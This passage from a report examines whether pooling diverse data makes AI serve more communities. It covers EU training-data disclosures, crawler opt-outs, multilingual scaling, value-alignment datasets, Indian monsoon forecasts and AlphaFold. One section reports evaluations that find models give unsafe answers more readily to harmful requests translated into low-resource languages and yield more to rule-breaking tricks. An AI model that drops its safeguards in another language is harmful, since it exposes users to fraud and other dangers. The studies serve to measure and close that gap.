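All these counts cover public datasets. A frontier developer might have bought large Yoruba or Quechua archives that outsiders don't know about, or its filters might have removed most of the text in those languages.

The European Union's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content. The duty took effect in August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to enforce it since August 2026. Developers fill in a form meant as a "common minimal baseline", according to the Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025).

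OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) shows how little a completed form can reveal. OpenAI reports more than 10 trillion tokens of text and more than a million hours each of audio and video, but these are the form's highest bands, so the real amounts could be much larger. The sources include Common Crawl (a free archive of web pages), pages that OpenAI's crawler collected, private datasets, users' conversations, and material that earlier OpenAI models generated.

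OpenAI states only that the data is multilingual, with "strong English coverage" and "substantial representation" of other languages. It gives no share for any language or country. When asked for the most relevant domain names, it lists types of site, such as patent repositories and "region-specific portals". The form calls for a description of the languages rather than percentages, so even a careful answer could fail to show whose data the model learned from.

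Other large developers have disclosed about as little. The AI Accountability Lab's *GPAI Training Transparency* tracker, which grades the summaries, lists 80 of them, plus 46 models that appear to need a summary but don't have one. GPT-6 Astra's summary gets a C+ for transparency and a D+ for usefulness, and Anthropic's get similar grades. Smaller open projects, such as Pleias and the Swiss model Apertus, get the best grades, so fuller disclosure is possible, at least for developers with fewer trade secrets to protect.

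The rule is having some effect. When enforcement began, the lab had found a summary from only one Chinese company, according to its post *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026). The tracker now also includes ByteDance, Tencent and DeepSeek. In late August the Commission sent formal requests to more than 30 companies that had published no summary, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*.

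Since many developers use Common Crawl, public collections built from web pages offer some indirect evidence. *Whose Data, Whose Benchmark?* (2026) examines large collections of captioned images. The United States, which has about 4% of the world's people, accounts for 14% of the captions that the researchers could tie to a country in DataComp-1B and 16% in COYO-700M. *Where Do Images Come From?* (2026) finds that collections with English captions over-represent the United States, Britain and Canada, but that Japan comes first when the captions are Japanese. Outsiders still don't know how each developer filters such material or what other data it adds.

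### What keeps data apart

Some data never reaches a shared pool because governments restrict its movement. The Policy Center for the New South's *Internationally Fragmented Data Could Lead to Geopolitically Antagonistic AI* (2026), a brief from a Moroccan think tank, describes restrictions in Europe, China and the United States. European privacy law lets personal data move freely only to countries whose protection the European Commission considers adequate, and requires extra safeguards for transfers elsewhere. China requires companies to store certain data inside the country and controls the export of data that affects national security. Its censors also block many foreign websites and vet information that leaves. The United States has looser privacy rules, but in 2025 it restricted bulk transfers of sensitive personal data to countries such as China and Russia.

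Poorer countries often have a further motive for keeping data within their borders. In discussions for *Anticipatory Data Governance in the Age of AI* (Zable and Verhulst, 2026), nineteen experts described a fear that foreign companies will take local data and sell it back as AI services. The group was too small to show how common this fear is. The experts also warned that restricting access doesn't give a country the skills or computing power to use the data itself.

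These laws mostly concern personal, commercial and security data. Language models learn largely from public web pages, and many website owners are closing their pages to AI developers. They usually do this with robots.txt, a file in which they ask crawlers (programs that collect pages) to stay away from all or part of a site. According to *terms.txt* (2026), the share of tokens in major web collections under such restrictions rose from almost zero to more than 5% in the year to April 2024. For tokens from the best-maintained sites, it rose to more than a quarter.

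Most small sites haven't opted out of AI training. Lawenda (2026), in *Who sets the consent signal?*, checked 3.4 million sites in five European countries in October 2026. The share that had opted out ranged from 0.70% in Germany to 3.82% in the Czech Republic. Sites on a list of popular websites opted out 3.6 to 13 times as often as the rest.

Many owners of these sites never chose to opt out. Shoptet, a company that hosts online shops, opts its customers out unless they change a setting, and this default accounts for 78% of the Czech opt-outs. Without it, the Czech opt-out rate would be 0.84%. Archived pages suggest that Shoptet introduced the default in August or September 2026, so within a few weeks one company changed how much Czech text is available for training.

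Researchers who look for opt-outs in Common Crawl will undercount them, because sites that block its crawler rarely enter the archive. Lawenda measured the error with a random sample from the Slovak domain register and found that lists from Common Crawl missed about a third of the opt-outs.

Closures also change which sources remain. In May 2025, 60.0% of reputable news sites blocked at least one AI crawler, compared with 9.1% of misinformation sites, according to *Is Misinformation More Open?* (2025).

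Li, Haider and colleagues (2026), in *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries*, found a related shift in English web collections. Among pages from state-owned and state-funded news outlets, the share from government-controlled organisations, rather than independent broadcasters such as the BBC, rose from 39% in 2013 to 93% in 2025. The latest jump happened mainly because independent outlets blocked crawlers. The figures depend partly on how the researchers classify outlets, since they now count Voice of America as controlled. With labels from 2022, the share still rises from 33% to 82%.

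State media make up only about 0.2% of English pages, so this shift matters little for most questions. Their share is much higher in some smaller languages, reaching 7.8% in Belarusian and 17.8% in Uyghur. A few governments' broadcasters can therefore supply much of what a model learns in those languages.

### Whether fragmented data would produce hostile AI

The Policy Center for the New South brief argues that these barriers could lead to mutually hostile AI systems. Countries with different rules would build up different data, and models trained on it would give conflicting answers. People and governments who relied on those answers would then trust each other less.

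An experiment by Li and colleagues supports part of this. They asked four language models which country each of 251 disputed territories belongs to, in the languages of the countries that claim it, and gave the models state media articles to consult. A question in Russian about Crimea, for example, came either with articles from Russian outlets only or with articles pooled from the outlets of every country with a claim. When the models had only one country's articles, their answers varied more between languages and showed more national bias. The bias was strongest with articles written in English for foreign readers.

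But according to the brief, a global pool would also contain many contradictions, which could make it hard for a model to give coherent answers. The experiment supports this too, since the models' English answers agreed with Wikipedia less often with pooled articles than with one country's articles. Wikipedia isn't always right about disputed territory, so this is only a rough measure of accuracy.

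The models in the experiment were also fairly old, and they consulted the articles rather than training on them. Li and colleagues also cite a 2026 study by Waight and others, in which further training on Chinese state media made models more favourable to the Chinese government.

Contradictions in pooled data can be useful. Russian outlets wrote that Crimea "rejoined Russia", while Ukrainian outlets wrote that Russia "annexed" it, and a user of a model trained on both can learn that the two governments disagree. But pooling everything doesn't give both accounts equal weight. The English-language articles in this comparison included 215,984 from Russian state media and 4,066 from Ukrainian state media, a ratio of 53 to 1.

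The argument is weakest in claiming that data rules lead to conflicting models. A European limit on exporting customer records would hardly change a model's answers about Crimea, though censorship of news might. National data rules also haven't isolated models from one another, since Chinese developers have trained on the outputs of American models. And pooling the data wouldn't stop developers from making their models disagree. China requires generative AI to conform to its "core socialist values", and a developer could train a model on the whole web and then adjust its answers to comply.

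## Testing whether more diverse data serves more people

If the counter-claim is right, AI will serve a community better once that community's data reaches the pool. Researchers have tested this for languages, health and people's values. Pooling usually helps when a group needs a model to cover something extra, such as another language, but it can fail completely when two groups want opposite answers to the same question.

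### A fair comparison

A fair test is to train the same model twice, with and without the added data, and score both versions separately for every group. Comparing last year's model with this year's doesn't show whether the data helped, because the newer one is usually better for other reasons too.

Separate scores for each language matter because the average can rise even when the model gets worse for some users. Suppose 900 people use a model in Spanish and 100 use it in Quechua. It answers 80% of the Spanish questions correctly and 40% of the Quechua ones, so the average across users is 76%. After the developer adds new data, the scores are 90% and 35%. The average rises to 84.5%, but Quechua speakers get fewer correct answers than before.

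The tester also has to decide whether new data replaces old data or is added to it. Foroutan, Teiletche and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Multilingual Data Mixtures in Language Model Pretraining*, trained small models on 30 languages and varied the amount of English. When the total stayed at 100 billion tokens, more English meant less text in the other languages, and the models became worse at predicting text in those languages once English passed about 40%, though their scores on practical tests held up. When they kept 90 billion tokens of other languages and added English on top, even 60% English did little harm. A language's share of the pool can therefore shrink without hurting its speakers, provided the model still gets enough text in that language.

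### Aya and the languages it added

In 2024 the AI company Cohere's research lab released Aya, an open model that follows instructions in 101 languages. Volunteers around the world wrote some of its training examples in their own languages. *Aya Model* (2024) compares Aya with mT0x, which the same researchers trained to follow instructions in the same languages, using the same base model but different data. Aya's translation scores were higher by 36.1% for high-resource languages (those with plenty of digital text), 34.9% for mid-resource languages and 47.1% for low-resource languages.

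Aya's translation gains were largest for low-resource languages, partly because a percentage gain looks larger when the starting score is low. On two sets of multiple-choice tests, high-resource languages gained the most. Someone could therefore choose a test to support the claim that Aya helped either group more.

Aya also shows that adding languages can make a model worse if the data is poor. An earlier model, mT0, covered 46 languages and averaged 72.9% on unfamiliar tasks, but mT0x, its counterpart with 101 languages, averaged 65.8%. More than half of mT0x's data came from a handful of datasets with little variety. Aya covered the same 101 languages with a better mix of data and averaged 73.9%.

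Cohere's next model, Aya-23, covered only 23 languages. *Do Multilingual LLMs have specialized language heads?* (2026) explains that the team had decided that covering so many languages was hurting performance. *Assessing the Impact of Language Disparity on Multilingual Linguistic Ability* (2026) reports that TinyAya, a more recent small model in the family, still strongly favours the languages with the most data.

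### How large the language gap is now

On some tasks, the best models now do only slightly worse in smaller languages than in English. For *DeepSEA*, Han, Mishra and colleagues (2026) had professionals translate standard tests into 12 Southeast Asian languages. These are the percentages of school maths problems that several models solved.

| Model | English | Four high-resource languages | Eight low-resource languages |
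|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 99.2 | 96.5 | 96.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 98.8 | 96.4 | 95.4 |
| SEA-LION v4 27B | 96.0 | 92.7 | 83.8 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 96.0 | 91.7 | 83.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 87.6 | 67.3 | 38.8 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 93.2 | 78.3 | 36.2 |

The two models at the bottom are old and small, but people can run models of that size cheaply on their own hardware. A Khmer speaker who can't afford the best commercial models may therefore get much less from AI than an English speaker with the same budget.

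Comparing SEA-LION with Gemma 3 comes closest to testing a model with and without added data, because SEA-LION's developers started from Gemma 3 and trained it further for Southeast Asia. The extra training made almost no difference for the low-resource languages. SEA-LION scored 0.2 points higher in maths and 0.5 higher in reading comprehension, tied in science and did slightly worse at summaries. But nearly all of these tests were translated from English, so they wouldn't show any improvement in local knowledge.

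Other tests show wider gaps. One method has a model translate a text through several languages and back, then measures how much of the meaning survives. In *Round-Trip Translation Reveals What Frontier Multilingual Benchmarks Miss* (2026), Gemini 3 Flash scored 91.0 for high-resource languages and 75.4 for low-resource African and South American ones. The next-best model scored 43.7 on the low-resource group. In *Left Behind* (2026), Beibitkhan asked eight models 50 questions and found they did 13.8 to 16.7 percentage points worse in Kazakh and Mongolian than in English. The answers in those two languages still read fluently, which makes the errors harder to notice.

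Models also tend to score higher in languages with more data. *M-GATE* (Burkert, Peljak-Łapińska and Zelený, 2026) tested more than 50 models on 30 languages and found a correlation of 0.86 between translation quality and the logarithm of a language's share of Common Crawl, though it also found that newer models are narrowing the gap. The *African Languages AI Safety Readiness Report* (2026) found that models do better in African languages with more data, such as Hausa and Zulu, than in Wolof.

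This correlation doesn't prove that more text would close the gap. *Measuring the Cross-Lingual Comprehension Gap* (2026) points out that languages with little data often differ from English in other ways, such as their script. It gave five models the same evidence in different languages and found that Claude Sonnet 5 had the best English score but the largest drop in other languages.

Users work around some of these failures themselves. *Alignment Debt* (Oyemike, Akpan and Hervé-Berdys, 2025) surveyed 411 AI users in Kenya and Nigeria. Of the 385 with classifiable answers, 51.9% reported problems with language or culture, such as a system that misunderstood their accent or assumed Western customs. People respond by rephrasing questions or avoiding their own dialect. The survey has no comparison group in a rich country, so it can't show how much of this work is specific to Africa.

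### Safeguards in other languages

Developers train models to refuse harmful requests. If they do this only in English, the refusals don't fully carry over to other languages, according to *Multilingual Refusal Alignment for Safer Large Language Models* (2026). They carry over better between related languages, such as Polish and Czech.

The United Nations panel states that models produce unsafe answers more readily in low-resource languages. That is still true of some small open models. In *A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation* (2026), Llama 3.1 8B gave no unsafe answers to 75 harmful requests in English, but gave 35 out of 375 (9.3%) when software translated the same requests into five other languages. Software also judged the answers, so the exact rate is uncertain, but chance is unlikely to explain the difference.

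The leading developers have nearly closed this gap on a well-known test. *ROK-FORTRESS* (2026) repeated the test with 13 recent models in ten languages and found that every frontier model from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google was equally safe in high- and low-resource languages to within 1%. *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?* (2026) found that 22 of its 61 model configurations were easier to misuse in English than in other languages. In tests where people checked the answers, *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2026) found that safeguards were slightly weaker in other languages than in English, and weakest against attempts to trick a model into breaking its rules.

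A translated test can still miss local dangers. The UN panel gives the example of an AI-powered scam in East Africa that uses mobile money and local languages. A model might refuse in fluent Swahili to help with an American bank fraud but fail to recognise that scam. Its developer would need examples from people who know how local fraud works.

### Transfer, competition and translated data

Adding a language to a model has two opposite effects. What the model learns in one language can help it in another, but the languages also compete for the model's limited capacity. Longpre, Kudugunta and colleagues (2025), in *ATLAS*, measured both effects in 774 training runs and fitted this formula:

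prediction error = minimum + A × K^0.11 ÷ N^α + B × K^−0.04 ÷ D^β.

K is the number of languages, N is the size of the model, D is the amount of text per language, and the other letters are constants. As developers add languages, the N term grows because the languages share the model's limited capacity, and the D term shrinks because training on one language improves performance in others. Quadrupling K raises the N term by 16% and lowers the D term by 5%.

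To quadruple the number of languages without doing worse in any of them, a developer needs a model 1.4 times as large and 2.74 times as much text in total, which is 32% less text per language. Training then takes about 3.8 times as much computing power (1.4 × 2.74). Pooling therefore saves a lot of data, which is scarce in small languages, but hardly any compute. This favours developers that already have plenty of compute.

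Some languages help each other more than others. Spanish, Catalan and Portuguese are good partners, as are Indonesian and Malay. A shared script mattered even more than a shared language family. English was among the five most helpful partners for 19 of 30 languages, but Urdu and Pashto interfered with every other language in the comparison. A small language with a large relative in the pool will probably gain more than an isolated one.

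A larger model can reduce the competition between languages. *Scaling Multilingual Pretraining of Pixel Language Models* (2026) describes models that read text as images. When the researchers added languages without reducing the data for the original four, scores for those four fell on all five tests. A larger model recovered the losses and did better than before. In theory, wide coverage also doesn't seem to require an impractically large model. *There is No Theoretical Curse of Multilinguality For Embedding Space Structure* (2026) proves that the space a model needs to represent languages grows only with the logarithm of their number. Going from 100 languages to 1,000 would then take no more extra space than going from 10 to 100. The proof covers only one part of a model under ideal conditions, and real models do worse.

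Developers often fill gaps in training data by translating English text, which teaches a model the words of a language but little about its speakers' lives. For example, a request for help with a Thanksgiving menu may be translated into perfect Swahili, but few people in Tanzania would ask for that.

Translated data is still much better than none. *EuroAlpaca* (2026) reports results for a small Aya model tuned on different versions of the same instructions. In Nynorsk, one of the two written forms of Norwegian, the score was 0.162 before tuning, 0.238 after tuning on plain machine translations and 0.245 after tuning on instructions adapted to the local setting. The score measures how many words an answer shares with a reference answer, so cultural oddness in a fluent answer would barely affect it.

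Original text can also reflect an outsider's view. Peters, Espinoza and colleagues (2025), in *Towards culturally-appropriate conversational AI for health in the majority world*, note that data about a minority group often comes from people outside it. A model asked to speak for the group may then reproduce outsiders' stereotypes. Data in the right language may also come from the wrong country, as with the Portuguese datasets that Nwatu and colleagues counted.

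Peters and colleagues held eight workshops on health chatbots with people in Peru and Argentina and with Latin American migrants in Britain. They concluded that culture was inseparable from money, politics, geography and local services, and that more data alone might not be enough. In Peru, for instance, many people rely on small health posts that offer limited primary care, so telling them to see a specialist tomorrow is bad advice even when it is in their own language.

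### Genetic risk scores

Medicine offers a cleaner test, because whether someone has a heart attack doesn't depend on anyone's opinion. A genetic (or polygenic) risk score adds up the small effects of many DNA differences to estimate a person's chance of disease. Researchers find these differences by comparing the DNA of large numbers of people, most of whom have been of European ancestry.

In *Clinical use of current polygenic risk scores may exacerbate health disparities* (2019), Martin and colleagues compared the accuracy of these scores across ancestries. About 79% of participants in the genetic studies behind the scores were of European descent, compared with 16% of the world's population. Averaged over many traits, the scores were about half as accurate for people of East Asian ancestry as for Europeans, and less than a quarter as accurate for people of African ancestry.

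The scores are less accurate for populations other than the ones studied, partly because many of the DNA differences they use are only markers that sit near the real cause of disease. A marker that usually accompanies the cause in Europeans may not do so in Nigerians. Studying more Europeans makes the scores more precise for Europeans but doesn't fix this problem.

In *The power of genetic diversity in genome-wide association studies of lipids* (2021), Graham and colleagues pooled data on cholesterol and other blood fats from about 1.65 million people, 350,000 of whom had non-European ancestry. Adding people of other ancestries improved predictions across populations substantially more than adding more Europeans. In 2023, Patel and colleagues published a score for coronary artery disease that drew on five ancestry groups. It outperformed earlier scores in people of African, European, Hispanic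 and South Asian ancestry, but it still worked less well for people of African ancestry than for Europeans.

### Whose values the answers reflect

Opinions are harder to pool than language or genetic data. In 2023, Durmus and colleagues at Anthropic built GlobalOpinionQA, a set of 2,556 questions from international opinion surveys, and compared a model's answers with those of people in many countries. The model's answers were closest to those of people in the United States and some European and South American countries. Asking the questions in another language didn't reliably bring the answers closer to the views of its speakers. A model can therefore learn a language well without adopting the opinions common among its speakers.

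For *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) had 1,500 people from 75 countries talk to 21 models and rate the replies. The conversations were often about subjects such as religion or abortion. All the participants spoke English, and the group was whiter, more Western and more educated than the world's population.

Kirk and colleagues then simulated letting different groups of 100 Americans choose one model for everybody. All-white groups tended to choose models that the US population rated higher on average than those chosen by representative groups, but the all-white groups' choices left non-white Americans worse off. Judging by the average alone would again have been misleading, because it would have made the less representative groups look better. No model could please everyone. Even the most popular one had only a 45% chance of being a participant's first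 choice among four.

Asking more people also does little good if the answers they choose from are all alike. Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025), in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, surveyed 15,000 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. In every country, people varied widely in whether they preferred traditional or secular answers, and in whether they preferred answers that stressed security or self-expression. The 21 models in the study nearly always gave secular, self-expressive answers in English, and those answers matched only 41% of people's preferences.

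In one of their examples, a person writes, "I'm struggling with a loss." Some people want a reply that draws on their faith, and others want secular comfort. If all four candidate replies are secular, a religious rater can only choose the least bad one, and the developer doesn't learn what reply she wanted. Sets of four ordinary replies included a traditional one only 15% of the time. When the researchers asked a model for four replies with diverse values, the share rose to 60%.

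Deliberately varying the candidate replies made a large difference to training. Models tuned towards a particular set of values using ordinary candidates beat the original models hardly more often than chance, even when the candidates came from 21 different models. With deliberately varied candidates, the tuned models won about 70% to 90% of the time. An AI judge both chose the preferred replies and scored the results, so the exact figures depend on its judgement.

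Zhang and colleagues, most of whom work at Meta, used this method to build Community Alignment, a public dataset of 233,319 comparisons by 3,603 people in the same five countries. About two thirds of the comparisons are not in English. A developer can learn from the dataset that people disagree, but still has to decide what to do about it.

### When a larger share changes nothing

Suppose 1,000 people use a chatbot, and 900 want a secular reply to a message about grief while 100 want a religious one. The developer tunes the model to give the reply most raters prefer. The raters' preferences split the same way as the users', so the secular reply wins by 90% to 10%.

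If 400 of the 1,000 users instead want the religious reply, and the developer recruits raters in the same proportion, the secular reply still wins by 60% to 40%. Every religious user gets the same unwanted reply as before, even though their representation has quadrupled, and this won't change until they pass 50%.

Using ratings instead of votes helps the minority only if they care more than the majority. With a 10% share, religious users would have to feel nine times as strongly as secular users for their reply to win, but with a 40% share, they would need to feel only one and a half times as strongly. A larger share could therefore change which reply wins if their preference is strong.

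Real models also choose among replies with some randomness, but tuning can remove most of it. If tuning raises the odds of each reply to the tenth power, which is a plausible strength, odds of 60 to 40 become about 58 to 1, and the religious reply appears less than 2% of the time.

This is less of a problem with languages. A model can serve both Khmer and English speakers because the language of a question shows which language to answer in. But both groups of grieving users write the same sentence, and nothing in it shows which reply they want.

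### Serving people who disagree

One remedy is to vary the answer by user. The chatbot could ask the grieving person whether faith is a comfort, and then all 1,000 users could get the reply they want. Guessing from a name or a location would be quicker but would stereotype people. Some answers, such as whether a vaccine works, shouldn't vary, and somebody has to decide which ones.

Another option is to make local versions. Suppose that 300 of the 400 religious users live in one region along with 100 secular users. A religious version for that region and a secular version elsewhere would suit 300 + 500 = 800 people instead of 600. The other 200 would be minorities where they live. Since Zhang and colleagues found wide disagreement inside all five countries, national versions would also leave many people with a version that doesn't suit them. With an open-weight model, a community that has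 the skills and compute can at least make its own version without the developer's permission.

A third approach is to have the public write the rules. In 2023, Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit, ran an experiment called Collective Constitutional AI. About 1,000 Americans proposed 1,127 principles for a chatbot and cast 38,252 votes on one another's ideas. Anthropic turned the widely supported ones into a "constitution", a list of principles for training a model. It trained one model on the public's list and another on a list of its own, which overlapped with the public's by about half. Both models did equally well on language and maths tests, and the model trained on the public's list showed less social bias.

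The comparison was fair, and it suggests that involving the public needn't make a model less capable. But the method works by finding agreement, so the organisers left out statements that divided the participants, such as one about prioritising the needs of marginalised communities. A similar vote on the grief message would probably produce a principle like "be compassionate", which both sides support but which doesn't settle what the reply should say. Anthropic also decided whom to invite, how much agreement a principle needed and what to do with the result.

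### How the developer weighs the data

Diverse data most reliably improves a model's ability to understand a group's language, translate it or predict the group's diseases. Even then, the developer decides how much each group's data counts, and can leave languages in their natural proportions or show the model text from small languages more often. Foroutan and colleagues tried both with 25 to 400 languages, always keeping English at 40% of the training text. English test scores stayed at about 50% in the natural proportions, however many languages they added, but were 42% to 44% when they gave small languages extra weight.

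A company whose customers mostly write in English has a reason to prefer the natural proportions, while a public body in Laos might accept the loss. Neither choice is a technical mistake. But speakers of a small language can't determine the proportions by contributing more text, because the developer can sample that text less often.

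## Tracing who gains from pooled data

Data can improve a model without improving the lives of the people who supplied it. The developer may not offer the model in their country, or may charge more than they can afford. Anyone testing the counter-claim therefore has to follow one pool of data from its contributors to the model, then to a product, and then to the people who use it.

At each stage, the analyst should record who pays, who gets paid, and whom the party in charge could refuse. This power to refuse matters because a benefit is worth less if its provider can withdraw it.

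### Why pooling can help everyone at once

If one farmer sows a bag of seed, nobody else can use it. A table of rainfall records can serve every farmer in the country at the same time. Economists call such goods nonrival, and Charles Jones and Christopher Tonetti worked out what this means for data in *Nonrivalry and the Economics of Data* (2020). In a simplified version of their model, a firm's output is

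output = D^η × L,

where D is the amount of data the firm can use, L is its labour, and η measures how much data helps.

Suppose ten hospitals have 1,000 scans each and η is 0.06. If they pool their scans, each can use all 10,000, and each hospital's output rises by a factor of 10^0.06, or about 15%, with the same staff. With a hundred hospitals, the gain would be 32%. Pooling beds would not produce this gain, because two patients can't use the same bed at once.

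Firms still tend to keep data to themselves. Jones and Tonetti explain that a firm that sells its data may help a rival replace the firm, so firms share less than would be best for everyone. Data can also lose value through use. Oderinwale and Kazlauskas (2026), in *The Economics of AI Training Data*, give the example of test questions that leak into training data and then no longer measure anything.

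The products people make from the data may be rival goods. A weather forecast is easy to copy, but a dose of vaccine can protect only one person. When tracing a pool, it therefore helps to find the stage where something scarce enters, because whoever controls the scarce thing usually decides who benefits.

### The monsoon forecasts of 2025

The best case for the counter-claim comes from India, where the agriculture ministry sent AI-based forecasts to about 38 million farmers in 2025. The forecasts predicted when the monsoon's continuous rain would begin locally. A farmer who plants after the first showers can lose the crop if a dry spell follows. India's weather service already issued a good long-range forecast of the monsoon's start in Kerala, in the far south, but that date has little to do with when the rains start elsewhere.

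In *Decision-oriented benchmarking to transform AI weather forecast access*, Masiwal, Aitken and colleagues (2026) tested how well six AI models and one conventional physics-based model forecast the start of the rains. The AI models had learned mainly from ERA5, a reconstruction of the world's past weather based on observations from many countries. The researchers compared each forecast with the average date on which the rains had started in the past. In central India, for forecasts up to 15 days ahead, most models' errors were about two days smaller than the errors from using the average date. At 16 to 30 days, most models did no better than the average.

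The researchers chose two models, Google's NeuralGCM and the AIFS of the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF). The University of Chicago, which led the testing, announced that these two had predicted the monsoon best, but Masiwal and colleagues say that the sample was too small to rank the models and that practical reasons also affected the choice. GenCast needed about a hundred times as much computing, and the team couldn't run FuXi-S2S on current weather because its developers had not published the weights.

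At longer lead times, the AI models alone didn't reliably do better than a simple calculation based on past monsoon dates and whether the rains have started. Aitken, Masiwal and colleagues (2026), in *Designing probabilistic AI monsoon forecasts to inform agricultural decision-making*, point out that farmers already know whether the rains have started. In one region, past dates alone give a 9% chance that the monsoon will start in the week after 26 June, because it has usually started by then. If the rains haven't come yet, the chance is 42%. A forecast that does worse than this calculation could mislead a farmer who trusts it.

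The team therefore combined the two AI models with the simple calculation based on India's own rain-gauge records. It scored the forecasts by the average squared gap between the predicted probabilities and what happened. One week ahead, the combined forecast scored about 15% better than the simple calculation. The advantage shrank at longer lead times but lasted out to four weeks.

The 2025 season was a hard test because the rains reached southern India early and then stalled for almost three weeks. Both AI models, run on 20 May, predicted the early start and the pause.

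| Stage | Who paid | Who could refuse whom |
|---|---|---|
| Weather records | Mostly governments, through their weather services | Almost nobody, because the global record is free to use |
| AI models | Google, and the 35 countries behind ECMWF | Nobody, once the developers had published the models |
| Combined forecast | Universities, with some money from a fund backed by the Gates Foundation and the United Arab Emirates | The researchers could stop, but others could repeat their work |
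| Text messages | The Indian government | The ministry could stop sending them, and it reached only farmers on its registers |

The programme needed more than pooled data. The ministry already had a text-message service and the phone numbers of tens of millions of farmers. It sent the forecasts in five regional languages by text, which works on basic phones without internet access. Precision Development (2025), a nonprofit that advises farmers by phone, tested several versions of the messages with farmers to make sure they understood the probabilities. India also had more than a century of rainfall records for correcting the models. Many poor countries lack such records.

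Tenants and labourers were less likely to get a message from the programme because one of its main registers belongs to a support scheme for farmers who own land. Some tenants and labourers heard the forecast from neighbours.

### How much the farmers gained

The Indian government's Press Information Bureau, in *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Transforming Indian Agriculture* (2026), reports that 31% to 52% of farmers surveyed in two states changed their planting decisions because of the forecasts. Most adjusted how they prepared the land, when they sowed, or which crops and inputs they used. The surveys had no comparison group, so some of these farmers might have changed their plans anyway as the season developed. Precision Development's *Monsoon Onset Forecast Dissemination to Farmers in India* describes a randomised comparison of 2,058 farmers in Odisha, but it compared voice calls plus texts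 with texts alone, so it can show whether adding calls helps but not what farmers would have done without a forecast.

Aitken and colleagues argue that asking farmers about their decisions is a better test than measuring their harvests, provided that the farmers understand the forecast. A farmer who learns that a dry spell is likely may buy drought-tolerant seed that yields less in a normal year. If the dry spell doesn't come, the harvest is smaller, but the decision was still sensible.

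The strongest evidence on welfare comes from an earlier trial of a different forecast. *Beliefs, forecasts, and investments* (Burlig, Jina and colleagues, 2025) describes the trial, which covered 250 villages in Telangana. Farmers in 100 randomly chosen villages received a forecast from Germany's Potsdam Institute about 40 days before the monsoon, farmers in another 100 received nothing, and farmers in the other 50 were offered insurance. According to J-PAL's *The Impact of Long-Range Weather Forecasts for Farmers’ in India*, farmers who had expected the rains too late planted 21% more land after hearing the forecast, and those who had expected them too early planted 22% less.

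Food consumption per person rose by 7%. J-PAL gives the comparison group's consumption as $13.22 over 30 days, so the gain was about 93 cents a month. Severe floods that July made the effect on profits hard to measure.

Others have published much larger figures. Kulkarni (2026), in *How AI Weather Forecasts Are Transforming Farming In Telangana*, reports a World Bank finding that AI forecasts saved small farmers there up to $560. EPIC India reports that only some farmers saved that much. Telangana wasn't among the 13 states where the ministry sent its messages in 2025, so the figure can't describe that programme. According to an article on the University of Chicago's website, early forecasts nearly doubled farmers' annual incomes. If this refers to the Telangana trial, the results don't support it, because profits fell for farmers who scaled back and did not clearly rise for those who expanded.

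Michael Kremer, a Nobel laureate in economics, estimates that the forecasts probably earn farmers more than $100 for each dollar the government spends. He co-directs the Chicago project and co-founded Precision Development, so he isn't a neutral judge, but we can roughly check his estimate. The OpenAI Foundation's *AI forecasting for smallholder farmers* (2026) announces $60 million to bring weather and crop-disease forecasts to 100 million farmers over three years, or 60 cents each. At that cost, a hundredfold return would be $60 per farmer. The extra food in the Telangana trial would have been worth about $44 to a family of four if it had lasted a whole year. Kremer's figure is therefore not absurd, but the average farmer would have to gain more than $44 from a text message, whereas researchers gave the trial's farmers their forecast in person.

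Even small gains are worth having when they cost so little and reach so many people. The funding for the next stage also fits the counter-claim well, because the nonprofit that owns about a quarter of OpenAI is using some of its wealth to help poor farmers.

But India doesn't depend on that generosity. In May 2026 its weather service launched its own AI-assisted forecasts of the monsoon's start, covering 3,196 local areas in 15 states and one union territory, according to Rediff's *IMD Launches AI Monsoon Forecast Model* (2026). The University of Chicago's *UChicago team wins funding to develop AI weather forecasts for underserved areas* describes training for officials from ten other countries, which could let those countries do the same. This case shows that pooled data can help tens of millions of people, but nobody had concentrated control over the models, so we can't conclude that people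 would be as well off if one company could cut off their access.

### The Protein Data Bank and AlphaFold

In biology, one developer was generous at first and then less so. The Protein Data Bank is a free public archive of the three-dimensional shapes of proteins. It opened in 1971 with seven structures. Working out a single structure could take a laboratory years. Scientific journals came to require researchers to deposit their results, and by 2020 the archive held about 170,000 structures. Its managers have estimated that repeating the experiments would cost around $100,000 per structure, or about $17 billion in total. Taxpayers and charities paid most of the original cost.

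Google DeepMind trained AlphaFold 2 on this archive and paid nothing for the data. The program predicts a protein's shape from its chemical sequence, often about as accurately as an experiment. In 2021 the company published the code and opened a free database of predictions with the European Bioinformatics Institute. A year later the database covered more than 200 million proteins, over a thousand times as many as the archive. Anyone, including companies, may use the predictions if they give credit. By the company's count, more than 3 million researchers in over 190 countries had used AlphaFold by late 2025.

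AlphaFold 3, which came out in May 2024, also predicts how proteins bind to DNA and to potential drugs, so it is worth more to the pharmaceutical industry. This time Google DeepMind published no code. Scientists could use the model only through a website that barred commercial work and capped the number of predictions a day. More than a thousand people signed a letter of protest. In November 2024 the company released the code and began giving the weights to academics who applied for them.

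The terms it set then barred others from using the model commercially or training a similar model on its predictions, but its sister company Isomorphic Labs can use the technology to design drugs. Isomorphic had already signed agreements with Eli Lilly and Novartis that brought in $82.5 million upfront and could bring nearly $3 billion.

A biologist at a small drug company may have spent years working out structures that AlphaFold 3 learned from, yet Google DeepMind can refuse to let her use it at work. She has alternatives because the Protein Data Bank is still open to everyone. In November 2024, researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology released Boltz-1, a model with similar accuracy that companies may use freely. The restrictions on AlphaFold 3 delayed competitors by months but didn't stop them. Competing would have been much harder if Google DeepMind had owned the Protein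 Data Bank as well as the model.

### Flu samples and the vaccines made from them

Countries have long sent flu virus samples to laboratories that work with the World Health Organization. The laboratories watch for dangerous mutations and pass suitable strains to vaccine manufacturers. Until 2011, the countries that supplied the samples had no right to anything in return.

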